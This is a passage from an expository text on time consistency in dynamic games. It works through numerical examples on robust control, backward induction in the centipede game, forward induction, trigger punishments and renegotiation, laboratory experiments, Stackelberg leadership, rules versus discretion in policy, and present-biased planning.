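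This works only for changes the players have thought of, can observe and can assign probabilities to. It also makes the game larger. On a grid with ten values per variable, each additional variable multiplies the number of states by ten.

Bernhard and Deschamps (2016), in *Dynamic equilibrium in games with randomly arriving players*, do this for the number of players. At each step, at most one newcomer arrives, with a known probability that depends on how many are already there. All players are identical, and each chooses an action from the stage, the state and the current number of players. The method needs a separate value function for each number of players. When m players are present, the value of the next stage is

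(1 − p_m)V^m + p_mV^{m+1},

where p_m is the probability of an arrival and V^m is the value with m players. Working backwards then gives a subgame perfect equilibrium, though players may have to randomize. With ten steps and 100 states at each, it means solving up to 5,500 one-stage games, compared with 1,000 if the number of players were fixed. Bernhard and Deschamps point out that the task is much simpler if all players present act alike.

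When players cannot assign probabilities, they can design for a bad case instead. In the two-stage game, imagine an adversary who adds a disturbance d to the final state to make player 1's cost as high as possible, but pays a penalty of cd². Player 1 then minimizes the largest value that

(x1 + u1 + d)² + u1² − cd²

can take. A larger c means player 1 expects smaller disturbances. If c is greater than 1, the adversary's best choice is d = (x1 + u1)/(c − 1), and player 1's problem becomes minimizing

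(x1 + u1)²c/(c − 1) + u1².

With c = 2, the solution is u1 = −2x1/3, which is larger in magnitude than −x1/2. If c is less than 1, the adversary can raise the cost without limit, whatever rule is used.

At x1 = 4, the cautious rule raises player 1's remaining cost from 8 to 8.89 if nothing changes. If the state equation changes to x2 = 2x1 + u1, the remaining cost is 35.56 under the cautious rule, compared with 40 under the original rule and 32 if player 1 solves the problem again.

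A risk-sensitive player minimizes the expected value of an exponential function of the cost, which gives extra weight to very bad outcomes. If the final state is subject to a normally distributed shock with variance 1, minimizing the expected value of exp(cost/4) gives the same rule, u1 = −2x1/3. Engwerda and colleagues find this connection in games with several players, each of whom can have a different view of how strong the disturbance might be. In these games, the worst-case and risk-sensitive rules solve the same Riccati equations if the penalties match the attitudes to risk. Başar describes the worst-case approach as giving each player an adversary, so a game with N players becomes one with 2N.

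How we limit the adversary affects whether the cautious plan remains optimal. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, consider a decision-maker who distrusts a model and imagines an adversary distorting its probabilities. If the adversary is penalized for each distortion, as in the example above, the decision-maker's preferences are time consistent. If total distortion is instead capped for the whole problem, difficulties arise when the decision-maker reconsiders partway through. Starting again with the full set of distorted models would let the adversary shift distortion from events that have already happened to future ones. Hansen and Sargent avoid this by tracking how much distortion is still allowed as an additional state variable.

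## When the surprise comes from another player

When a player deviates from the equilibrium, the other players may learn something about that player, whereas they learn nothing about one another when a storm changes the state. Strong time consistency makes no distinction between the two cases, because it assumes that players expect everyone, including someone who has just deviated, to follow the equilibrium from then on.

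This assumption makes no difference in the two-stage game, because player 2 has no further move. Now let player 2 also act in the second stage, adding v1 to the final state at a cost of v1². From any x1, the only equilibrium of that stage is for each player to choose −x1/3. Suppose player 2 does next to nothing in the first stage, so x1 is 6 instead of about 4.8. The equilibrium prescribes −2 for both players, which would add 8 to player 1's cost. But player 1 may suspect that player 2 will do nothing again, in which case choosing −2 adds 16 + 4 = 20, while −3 adds 9 + 9 = 18. If player 1 thinks player 2 will do nothing with probability p and otherwise choose −2, player 1's best action is −2 − p, which matches the equilibrium only if p is zero.

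### The backward-induction paradox

Game theorists have mostly argued about this assumption using the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981 to show how counterintuitive backward induction can be, as *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) recounts. Two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game or pass. Here is a version with three moves, in which players want high payoffs instead of low costs:

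| How the game ends | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at once | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1 passes, player 2 stops | 1 | 4 |
| Both pass, then player 1 stops | 6 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 8 |

At the last move, player 1 prefers 6 to 5 and stops. Player 2 expects this, prefers 4 to 3, and stops one move earlier. Player 1 therefore stops at once, and the players receive 2 and 1, although both would do better if nobody stopped. These strategies are strongly time consistent.

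Suppose player 1 passes anyway. Player 2 planned to stop because a rational player 1 would stop at the last move. But a player 1 who reasoned that way would already have stopped. If q is the probability that player 1 will pass again, passing gives player 2 an average of 3 + 5q, which is more than the 4 from stopping if q is above 1/5. If player 2 would respond by passing, a rational player 1 should pass at the first move, planning to stop at the last one and collect 6. But once player 2 realizes this, q is low again and player 2 should stop.

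The economist Ken Binmore, who questioned backward induction in a 1987 paper, holds that rational players might not follow their backward-induction strategies after a deviation. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that players reach the backward-induction outcome if they have common knowledge of rationality. This means that everyone knows everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The theorem also requires players to be rational at positions they know the game will not reach, and much of the dispute is about what this requirement means.

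*Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey by Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul, contrasts Aumann's theorem with work by Philip Reny and Elchanan Ben-Porath, in which common certainty of rationality does not imply backward induction. Unlike knowledge in Aumann's sense, certainty can be mistaken. Suppose player 2 is certain that player 1 is rational and will stop at once. If player 1 passes instead, player 2 will conclude that player 1 passes out of habit, and will pass too. Player 1 foresees this, passes, and then stops at the last move for a payoff of 6. Both have acted rationally given their beliefs, and each was certain at the start that the other was rational.

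Reny argued that once player 1 has passed, the players can no longer hold the common belief in rationality that backward induction seems to require. If both still believed in each other's rationality, and believed that the other did too, player 2 would stop and player 1 would have known this in advance, so passing would have been irrational. Reny found that many games contain positions like this.

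*Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) traces a similar disagreement between Aumann and Robert Stalnaker to how they interpret the words "if the player were to reach" a position. When imagining that player 1 has passed, Aumann leaves player 2's expectations about the last move unchanged, while Stalnaker allows the pass to change them. Halpern's model can represent both interpretations, and each man's theorem holds under his own interpretation. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), Binmore also came to accept that Aumann's claim is defensible under a different interpretation of knowledge.

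In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter show that if a separate agent makes each decision, players need to know that players will be rational at later decisions to play backward induction, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. Player 2 can therefore regard the first pass as irrational and still stop, if sure that player 1 will be rational at the last move.

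The usual reason for being sure is that deviations are independent slips, like the trembles in Selten's theory. A slip at the first move then makes another no more likely, so q stays small. But player 2 also has to consider how common slips are compared with other reasons for passing, and if slips are rare, even a rare habit of passing can undermine the defense. Suppose a rational player 1 slips 1% of the time, while one player in a hundred passes every time out of habit. After a pass, the chance that player 1 is a habitual passer is about one half, and player 2 should pass. Player 2 should stop only if fewer than about one player in 420 is a habitual passer.

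### Forward induction

A player may also make a surprising move deliberately, expecting to gain from it. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that players should take this into account, and game theorists call this reasoning forward induction.

In one solution of the dating game described earlier, player 1 stays at home at a cost of 2, because if player 1 went out, both players would go to the fashion show. But suppose player 1 does go out. The fashion show would cost player 1 at least 3, which is worse than staying at home, so player 2 should infer that player 1 is heading for the football game and go there too. Player 1 can foresee this and should go out, since attending the football game together costs player 1 only 1. Forward induction thus rules out the solution in which player 1 stays at home, even though it is strongly time consistent.

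This reasoning uses an option that player 1 no longer has. Once both are out, their remaining game is the same as if player 1 had never been able to stay at home, in which case neither event would stand out. A feedback strategy prescribes the same actions in both situations unless the state includes the forgone option.

In the centipede game, forward induction supports stopping. A rational player 1 gives up a certain payoff of 2 only in the hope of getting 6, and so intends to stop at the last move. Player 2 should therefore stop before that, which is also the best response if the pass was an independent slip. Passing is better for player 2 only if player 2 thinks player 1 is likely enough to pass again.

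### Punishments that depend on the past

Players may also respond to a deviation because their strategies include a punishment for it. In the threat equilibrium of the two-stage game, carrying out the punishment would hurt player 1. In a game that never ends, a punishment can be each player's best choice once it starts.

Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, use a game with a low and a high state, which could represent the stock of fish in a pond. In every period, two players each cooperate or defect, with these payoffs in cents:

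| | Low state | High state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100 each | 200 each |
| One defects alone | 125 for the defector, 30 for the other | 280 for the defector, 130 for the other |
| Both defect | 60 each | 190 each |

The game starts in the low state and moves to the high state only if both players cooperate. It returns to the low state only if both defect. The discount factor is 0.75, so a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.75 now.

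In the only symmetric equilibrium in feedback strategies without randomizing, both players cooperate in the low state and defect in the high state, so the state alternates. If L and H are the game's values to each player from the low and high states, then L = 100 + 0.75H and H = 190 + 0.75L, which gives L = 554.3 and H = 605.7.

Now suppose both players cooperate in both states until somebody defects, and follow the feedback equilibrium forever after. In the high state, continued cooperation is worth 200/(1 − 0.75) = 800. Defecting is worth

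280 + 0.75 × 605.7 = 734.3,

so it does not pay. In the low state, cooperation is worth 100 + 0.75 × 800 = 700 and defection 125 + 0.75 × 554.3 = 540.7. Once the punishment has started, neither player can gain by leaving it, because it is itself an equilibrium from both states.

These strategies are therefore optimal after every history, and the equilibrium is strongly time consistent. They are not feedback strategies, because in the high state each player cooperates if nobody has ever defected and defects otherwise. Memory is essential because if a player always cooperated in the high state, the other could collect 280 there in every period.

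The players also need to care enough about the future. With a discount factor of 0.6, cooperation in the high state would be worth 500 and defection 514.4. The trigger strategy works only if the discount factor is at least about 0.64.

### Renegotiation

The punishment hurts both players. After a defection in the high state, each can expect 605.7, but if they agreed to forgive and cooperate again, each could expect 800. If they expect to forgive, however, defecting is worth 280 + 0.75 × 800 = 880, and cooperation breaks down. Strong time consistency does not rule out such an agreement, because it covers only changes that one player makes alone.

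In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a stricter condition for repeated games. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for every player than another of its continuations. In a game with a state, it makes sense to compare continuations from the same state. If the rules of a feedback equilibrium in an endless game depend only on the state, the equilibrium has only one continuation from each state and so meets the condition. The trigger strategy fails because both players prefer cooperation to punishment.

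A different punishment can solve the problem by rewarding the player who carries it out. Suppose that after a defection in the high state, the offender must cooperate for two periods while the other player defects, and both then cooperate again. Defecting is now worth

280 + 0.75 × 130 + 0.75² × 130 + 0.75³ × 800 = 788.1,

which is still less than 800. The other player can expect 940 when the punishment starts and so has no wish to forgive. One period of punishment would be too short, because defecting would then be worth 827.5.

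The offender must also be willing to accept the punishment, which leaves them with 677.5. If they defect instead, both players have defected and the state becomes low. The players then cooperate once to restore the high state, and the punishment starts again. Refusing is worth only about 646, so the offender does better by accepting. If the players treat any other deviation by one player in the same way, they can sustain cooperation without having a shared reason to abandon a punishment.

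### The choice between feedback strategies and memory

Many economists consider only feedback strategies because infinite-horizon games usually have a huge number of other equilibria. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) gives an example in which two players decide whether to try a risky option and both see the results. The state is their shared belief about whether the option is good. There is only one symmetric feedback equilibrium, but if the players are optimistic enough at the start, subgame perfect equilibria produce a continuum of payoffs. These equilibria all have the same total number of unsuccessful trials but differ in when those trials happen.

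Feedback strategies are also simple, and the noise argument by Bhaskar and colleagues gives another reason to expect them when players move one at a time. But Vespa and Wilson point out that strategies which cooperate until someone defects and then switch to the feedback equilibrium are about as easy to work with. An economist who excludes these strategies may rule out cooperation that players could sustain, which can change both estimates and policy conclusions. A theorist who expects players to renegotiate may still prefer the feedback equilibrium, but the two-period punishment shows that cooperation can survive renegotiation.

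### What people do in the laboratory

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found behavior far from the subgame perfect prediction in the first centipede experiment, in 1992, according to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Ismail, which finds much more cooperation when the total payoff grows as the game continues. When the total is constant, subjects tend to stop early, often at the first move. The 2026 paper proposes an equilibrium concept in which players treat past moves as evidence about each other's complete plans.

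Subjects may pass because they care about more than their own money, rather than because they reason differently about deviations. In that case, they are not trying to maximize the payoffs in the table. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede Game* (2026) links cooperative play to the chance of ending with a fair division.

Experiments with a changing state can test feedback strategies more directly. In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) had 129 students at Caltech and Columbia play in groups of three or five. In each period, each subject divided an endowment between themselves and a shared stock, which benefited everyone while the game lasted. A die roll ended the game with probability 0.25 after each period, which gives the same incentives as a discount factor of 0.75. Subjects could withdraw money from the stock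 in some sessions but not in others.

The two theories make opposite predictions about this difference. In the feedback equilibrium, players invest more if withdrawals are impossible, because nobody can consume the contributions. If players reach the best equilibrium with memory, the stock should be at least as high when withdrawals are possible, because players can punish a deviation by running down the stock. The table shows the stock after about ten periods.

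| Withdrawals | Group size | Feedback equilibrium | Observed median | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 3 | 7.1 | 16 | 576 |
| Possible | 5 | 5.5 | 26 | 800 |
| Impossible | 3 | 43.6 | 306 | 576 |
| Impossible | 5 | 42.2 | 350 | 800 |

The direction of the difference fits the feedback equilibrium. The stock was also fairly close to the predicted level when withdrawals were possible, even though strategies with memory could have sustained a stock of 520 in groups of three. But the stock was seven or eight times the prediction when withdrawals were impossible.

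Subjects also gave some evidence of how people act off the equilibrium path. In the first period, the median investment was between 10 and 15 per person, compared with less than 4 in equilibrium. Subjects who could withdraw money then did so, and the stock fell back toward its equilibrium level, as feedback strategies would require. But subjects also tended to invest more after the rest of their group had invested more, even when the stock was the same. Battaglini and colleagues classify 27% of subjects as conditional cooperators when withdrawals were possible and 79% when they were not.

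Battaglini and colleagues also had another 54 subjects play one-period games that allowed withdrawals. On top of the usual payoff, subjects received what the feedback equilibrium would have earned them in later periods. They had no later periods in which to reward or punish anyone, so if players of the full game looked only at the stock, both groups should have invested the same amounts. In 11 of the 16 combinations of group size and starting stock, investment did not differ significantly between the two games. In the other five, subjects invested more in the full game. The largest gap was in groups of three with a stock of 35, where subjects added an average of 4.2 each in the full game and withdrew an average of 7.5 each in the one-period game.

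Buechel, Dubois and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment on conserving a resource. As the feedback equilibrium predicts, people conserved less when several of them shared the decision and more when the threshold for sustainability was lower. These comparisons test predicted outcomes, which people could also produce if they took the past into account.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020), the most common behavior fit feedback equilibrium strategies, and subjects found it hard to cooperate even when they had much to gain. Subjects used feedback strategies less as the gains from cooperation increased.

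Vespa and Wilson had 42 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara play the two-state game above and found much less feedback play. They estimated which strategies best explained each subject's choices. About one fifth of play fit the feedback equilibrium, while strategies that can maintain joint cooperation accounted for over 60%. Subjects were significantly less likely to keep cooperating in the high state after their partner defected.

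Across eight versions of the game and 350 subjects, the amount of feedback play depended on how the players affected each other. When the state changed at random instead of in response to the players' actions, nearly 60% of play fit the feedback equilibrium, which in that version is always to defect. Feedback play also became more common when a player's action no longer affected the other's immediate payoff. Adding small random payoffs, which increased the number of states from 2 to 22, did not make feedback play more common. In a later experiment, Vespa and Wilson (2019) again found that subjects respond to how their actions change the state, as theories with memory predict.

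*An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game* (Benchekroun, Engle-Warnick and Tasneem, 2014) is the closest experiment to the differential games discussed earlier. In Montreal, 67 pairs of subjects harvested a growing resource in continuous time, adjusting their extraction rates with a slider for up to four minutes. This game has a continuum of feedback equilibria, so assuming feedback strategies does not give a single prediction. In the last game, 25 pairs built up enough stock to sustain the most profitable extraction rate, and 9 pairs exhausted the resource.

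Benchekroun and colleagues fitted a separate rule to each of 804 sets of choices. Extraction was a linear function of the stock in 28% of cases and a nonlinear one in 58%. In the other 14%, subjects followed rules of thumb, typically waiting for the stock to grow and then extracting at a constant rate. These figures overstate how many subjects used pure feedback strategies, because in about half the cases subjects also responded to their partner's previous extraction rate.

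## Plans abandoned even on their own path: leaders and changing preferences

A Nash equilibrium with additive costs can stop being optimal only off its path. A plan that a leader announces before the other players act can stop being optimal even when everything goes as expected. The leader chooses the plan partly to influence the others, and no longer has that reason to follow it once they have acted.

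The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described such leadership in 1934, in markets where some firms dominate others. Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *On the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, extended the idea to games played over time. In a second paper, *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (1973), they explain that one player may be able to lead because the other does not know the leader's costs, takes longer to compute a strategy, or is smaller or weaker.

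### An announced plan in the two-stage game

Suppose player 1 announces both u0 and u1 before player 2 chooses v0, and player 2 believes the announcement. Player 2 then minimizes (7 + u0 + u1 + v0)² + v0², which gives

v0 = −(7 + u0 + u1)/2.

Player 2 removes half of whatever the announced actions would leave, and the other half is the final state. Player 1's cost is therefore

(7 + u0 + u1)²/4 + u0² + u1²,

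which is smallest at u0 = u1 = −7/6. Player 2 replies with −7/3, and the state goes from 7 to 3.5 to 2.33. Player 1's cost is 8.17, compared with 9.19 in the open-loop Nash equilibrium, where neither player moves first. Player 2's cost is 10.89.

At x1 = 3.5, however, player 1's best action is −1.75, not −7/6. Switching to it lowers player 1's total cost to 7.49. It also lowers player 2's cost, to 8.51, because the state ends closer to zero. Both players would therefore rather abandon the plan when it is time to carry it out.

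The plan made sense at the start because of player 2's reply. At the announced actions, pushing slightly harder in the second stage lowers player 1's remaining cost at a rate of 7/3 per unit. But if player 1 announces the harder push in advance, player 2 pushes half a unit less for each extra unit, which raises player 1's cost at the same rate and cancels the gain. After player 2 has moved, that reply can no longer change, so pushing slightly harder lowers player 1's cost.

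In longer games, an extra variable measures how much the leader's present action matters through decisions the follower has already made. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Time-Consistent Policies*, explain that this variable is zero at the start, when there are no such decisions, and usually nonzero later. A leader who solves the problem again partway through resets it to zero and gets a different plan. The same kind of variable appears in the matrix equations of *Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games*.

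If player 2 foresees the change of plan, the announcement hurts player 1. Given u0 = −7/6 and expecting player 1 to choose −x1/2 later, player 2 pushes by only 7/6. The middle state is then 4.67, and player 1's cost is 12.25.

### Leading one stage at a time

In the feedback Stackelberg solution, the leader cannot commit to later actions but still moves first within each stage. For example, in *Feedback Stackelberg-Nash equilibria in difference games with quasi-hierarchical interactions and inequality constraints* (Mohapatra, Reddy and Zaccour, 2024), a manufacturer sets a wholesale price in each period, and a retailer then sets the price to consumers. We find the solution by working backwards as before, but at each stage we solve a leader-follower game instead of a simultaneous one.

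In the two-stage game, player 1 will choose u1 = −x1/2 from any x1. Player 2 sees u0 and minimizes x1²/4 + v0², so v0 = −x1/4 and x1 = 4(7 + u0)/5. Player 1 therefore minimizes

u0² + 8(7 + u0)²/25,

which gives u0 = −56/33, or about −1.70. Player 1's cost is 11.88, against 12 in the feedback Nash equilibrium.

| Player 1's position | u0 | v0 | u1 | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
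| Announces both actions and is bound by them | −1.17 | −2.33 | −1.17 | 8.17 | 10.89 |
| Announces both, is believed, then switches | −1.17 | −2.33 | −1.75 | 7.49 | 8.51 |
| Announces both but is not believed | −1.17 | −1.17 | −2.33 | 12.25 | 6.81 |
| Moves first in each stage | −1.70 | −1.06 | −2.12 | 11.88 | 5.62 |
| Has no lead | −2 | −1 | −2 | 12 | 5 |

Moving first in the opening stage is worth only 0.12 to player 1, and being able to commit to the second action as well adds a further 3.71.

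The stage-by-stage solution is strongly time consistent. Başar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) explain in *On the Dominance of Capitalists Leadership in a 'Feedback-Stackelberg' Solution* that it corresponds to a feedback equilibrium of a game with twice as many stages, in which the leader and the follower alternate, so our earlier argument about working backwards applies.

In a game with a single stage and a single Nash equilibrium, a leader can never do worse than in that equilibrium, since they can always announce their part of it. Over several stages this is no longer true, as Simaan and Cruz found. Here is a small case. In the last stage, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, with these costs to players 1 and 2:

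| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Bottom | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |

If the two players choose simultaneously, player 1 prefers Top whatever player 2 does, player 2 chooses Left, and the costs are 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If player 1 leads, player 1 does best to announce Bottom. Player 2 then chooses Right, and the costs are 1 and 3. In a longer version of the game, player 2 can first choose to stay out, at a cost of 5 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. Without a leader, player 2 enters. If player 1 leads in the last stage, player 2 stays out to avoid the cost of 3, and player 1's cost is 5 instead of 2. Player 1 would like to promise not to lead, but cannot make that promise binding.

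Leadership can also help both sides. Başar and colleagues study a model in which workers decide what share of output to claim for consumption and capitalists decide how much of the rest to invest. Large claims reduce output, for example through strikes. Suppose output is 100 if workers claim 50% and 85 if they claim 80%, and each unit invested is later worth 1 to the workers and 0.9 to the capitalists. If both sides decide at once, capitalists invest nothing, so the workers claim 80% and get 68, while the capitalists get 17. If capitalists first commit to investing 60% of what the workers leave, a claim of 50% is worth 50 + 30 = 80 to the workers, and a claim of 80% is worth only 78.2. The workers therefore claim 50%, and the capitalists get 20 + 27 = 47.

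In the full model, both groups likewise do better when capitalists lead in each period, but nothing changes when workers lead. Başar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of a similar model, in which one side announces its whole course of action in advance. In that study, both sides gain no matter who leads, but each would rather follow.

### Announcing a rule instead of a list

So far player 1 has announced fixed actions. A leader who can announce how u1 will depend on x1 has far more power. Suppose player 1 announces u0 = 0, and u1 = 0 if x1 is zero but u1 = 100 otherwise. Player 2 then removes the whole state alone, at a cost of 49 to itself and zero to player 1, because any other choice would cost player 2 more than 5,000.

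A milder example shows how control theorists used this idea in the late 1970s. Let player 1's cost also include half of v0². If player 1 could choose everyone's actions, the best choice would be u0 = u1 = −1.4 and v0 = −2.8, which takes the state from 7 to 2.8 to 1.4. If u0 and u1 are fixed at −1.4, player 2 would push by only 2.1. But player 1 can announce the rule

u1 = x1 − 4.2,

which gives −1.4 at x1 = 2.8 and a weaker push at higher states. Player 2's cost becomes (7 + 2v0)² + v0², which is smallest at v0 = −2.8. Player 1 gets the best conceivable outcome without choosing player 2's action.

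On this path, player 1 has no reason to depart from the announced rule, because −1.4 is also the best action at x1 = 2.8. The rule is therefore weakly time consistent, unlike the announced list, but it is not strongly time consistent. If player 2 pushes by 1.8, x1 is 3.8, where the rule prescribes −0.4 but the best action is −1.9. Following the rule there adds 4.5 to player 1's cost.

The constant 4.2 is 0.6 times x0, so the rule requires remembering x0. In longer linear-quadratic games, a leader can often get the same result by making each action depend linearly on the current and previous states, even with several followers. The method is simplest when only the leader acts in the last stage, because the leader can then respond to everything the follower does. Mohapatra and colleagues describe it as an incentive approach to a problem that is otherwise hard to solve because both players choose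 whole strategies.

### Governments and expectations

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argue that governments are in the position of such a leader. What people do today depends on the policies they expect later. A government that chooses the best policy in each situation as it arises ignores this effect, because people have already acted on those expectations by the time it chooses. Kydland and Prescott call the resulting policy "consistent but suboptimal", and it corresponds to the backward solution.

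One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. Suppose a group of residents gains 3 by living there, floods would cause damage of 15, and a dam costs 10. If people expected no dam, they would stay away. But once the houses stand, the government does better to build the dam. People expect this, so they build houses there, and society loses 7. With patents, the government is tempted to withdraw protection instead. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

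Kydland and Prescott's best-known example is inflation. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. They use a diagram, but a numerical example also works. Suppose the natural rate is 5% and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. The government minimizes the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment.

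| | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect zero, and the government keeps to it | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| People expect zero, and the government surprises them | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| People expect what the government will choose | 2.5 | 5 | 31.25 |

If people expect zero inflation, the government gains by creating some. People who understand this expect 2.5%, the rate at which the government no longer wants to surprise them. Unemployment is then back at 5%, and the government has gained nothing from the inflation.

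The problem can arise without a selfish government or a divided society. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even if all households are identical. Player 1's change of plan, which benefits player 2, is another example.

Kydland and Prescott also simulate a government that sets a tax credit for investment. The government estimates how firms invest, computes the best policy as if that behavior were fixed, and repeats both steps after firms have adapted. In most cases the process converged to the consistent policy, and they always found a simple feedback rule that did better, usually by a wide margin. In one case, the first two rounds improved the outcome, but the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit unchanged. In another, the process never converged, and each round made the economy fluctuate more.

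The best linear feedback rule in these simulations depended on the initial state of the economy. A government that looked for the best rule again later would therefore choose a different one, even though none of the rules compared used memory.

### When an announced plan lasts

An announcement creates no time inconsistency if it does not affect what followers do beforehand. Kydland and Prescott mention this exception, and Karp and Lee show that it is more common than it seems. They build on a 1997 paper by Xie about a government that taxes people who save.

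Suppose a saver's utility is the logarithm of consumption, future utility is discounted at 4% a year, and wealth earns a constant return. The government takes a share of wealth each year. A higher future tax encourages the saver to consume more now by making saving less rewarding, but also to consume less by making them poorer. With logarithmic utility, these effects cancel exactly. The saver consumes 4% of their wealth each year whatever taxes the government announces. Because the government can't influence consumption by announcing future taxes, it has no reason to revise its plan.

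Karp and Lee find the general condition for taxes that multiply a function of wealth by a rate that varies over time. The tax must reduce the saver's lifetime utility by an amount that does not depend on wealth. For many combinations of utility and production functions, they can construct a tax schedule that meets this condition, though the tax may not be proportional to wealth or income. They exclude cases where the government can achieve the best possible outcome, for example with an equal tax per person, because it then has nothing to gain from changing course.

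Such a plan may still be only weakly time consistent. If wealth unexpectedly leaves the planned path, the government may want different tax rates. In the example, the government has no reason to change the rate if people also value public spending by its logarithm, with the same weight as consumption, because the best tax is then 2% of wealth at every level of wealth.

In the Leitmann-Schmitendorf advertising game, the leader can influence the follower by announcing its future advertising. Cellini and colleagues classify the game as one where it cannot, because the leader's advertising does not appear in the follower's first-order condition. But it does appear in the equation for λ, the value of market share to the follower. With the numbers used earlier and the end of the game far away, λ settles near 1/(0.5 + b), where b is the leader's advertising rate. If b is 1/6, the follower also advertises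 at 1/6. If the leader announces a rate of 0.3, market share is worth less to the follower, who cuts advertising to 0.1. The leader therefore has a reason to announce heavy advertising for later and then do less of it. The result about the Nash equilibrium of this game still stands.

### What can replace commitment

The simplest substitute for a binding promise is a penalty for breaking it. In the two-stage game, player 1 gains 0.68 by abandoning the announced u1, but a fine of 1 is not enough to prevent this, because player 2 can increase the gain. If player 2 pushes by only 7/6, x1 is 4.67, and player 1 would gain 2.72 by switching. Player 1 then pays the fine and pushes harder, and player 2's cost is 6.81 instead of 10.89. The fine has to be large enough for states that the plan never reaches, and player 2 has nothing to gain from this move only if the fine is at least about 8.6.

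Kydland and Prescott suggest that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. In the two-stage game, a delay of one stage would make player 1 fix u1 before player 2 acts, and any later change would come too late to matter. Kydland and Prescott also want rules to be simple, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them, and hard to change except in an emergency.

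A constitution can protect people from a majority tempted to take their property. Kydland and Prescott point out that the majority itself may want this protection. If workers control policy but cannot expropriate capital, owners save more, which raises wages.

All these devices make it harder to respond to surprises. If a shock with standard deviation σ hits x1, player 1's expected cost is 8.17 + σ² under the binding plan and 11.88 + σ²/2 when player 1 leads stage by stage, so the binding plan is better as long as σ is below about 2.7.

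Without such a device, a policymaker can give up some of the leader's advantage. Miller and Salmon (1985), in *Policy Coordination and Dynamic Games*, compare several ways to do this for governments facing currency markets that anticipate policy. In one, called "loss of leadership", the government takes the path of the exchange rate as given, and the market's forecast must prove correct. In the two-stage game, this corresponds to the open-loop Nash equilibrium, which is only weakly time consistent.

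### One person as several players

A single person can face the same problem if their preferences change with time. The economist Robert Strotz studied this in 1955 and treated the person's successive selves as separate players. *Me, myself and I* (Hernández and Possamaï, 2021) summarizes the three kinds of people he described. A precommitted person makes a plan and keeps to it even if their preferences change. A naive person keeps making new plans without expecting to revise them. A sophisticated person anticipates the revisions and chooses the best plan they will actually follow.

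Suppose a student has 14 hours of work to do in three days. The unpleasantness of a day's work is the square of the hours worked that day. The student has present bias, which means that on any given day the student counts that day's work fully but later work at only one third.

On day 1, the student's ideal plan is to work 2, 6 and 6 hours. But on day 2, with 12 hours left, working 6 and 6 has a cost of 36 + 12 = 48, while working 3 and 9 has a cost of 9 + 27 = 36, so a naive student switches. This happens because the student gives days 2 and 3 equal weight on day 1, but on day 2 gives day 2 three times the weight of day 3. If each day's delay reduced the weight by the same factor, the relative weight of the two days would never change. According to Hernández and Possamaï, Strotz proved that this constant-rate, or exponential, discounting is the only kind that keeps preferences consistent.

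A sophisticated student works backwards. On day 3 they do whatever is left. With R hours left on day 2, they minimize h² + (R − h)²/3 and so work R/4 hours. On day 1 they take this rule as given and minimize

h² + (5/24)(14 − h)²,

which gives 70/29, or about 2.41 hours.

| Student | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Cost as judged on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 2 | 6 | 6 | 28 |
| Naive | 2 | 3 | 9 | 34 |
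| Sophisticated | 2.41 | 2.90 | 8.69 | 33.8 |

Foresight helps very little here. A binding deadline for half of the later work would help far more, because it would stop the student from putting the work off on day 2.

The sophisticated strategy is an equilibrium among the student's selves from every state. For example, if the student falls ill on day 1 and does nothing, the strategy prescribes 3.5 hours on day 2, which is what the student then prefers. But passing the single-stage test guarantees that a strategy is optimal only if the player's preferences are stable. On day 1, the student would still gain by changing the hours for all three days at once, but can't control what the later selves choose.

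Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak applied the same idea in 1968 to generations that disagree about how much to save. Kydland and Prescott use a version of Phelps and Pollak's solution for policy without a final period. In continuous time, each self makes decisions for only an instant, so the "weak" and "strong" equilibria mentioned earlier concern only short deviations.

### Preferences that change with the state

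Preferences may also shift because the situation changes. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, consider governments that each want to return the national debt to the level they inherited. As debt drifts up, each new government adopts a higher target.

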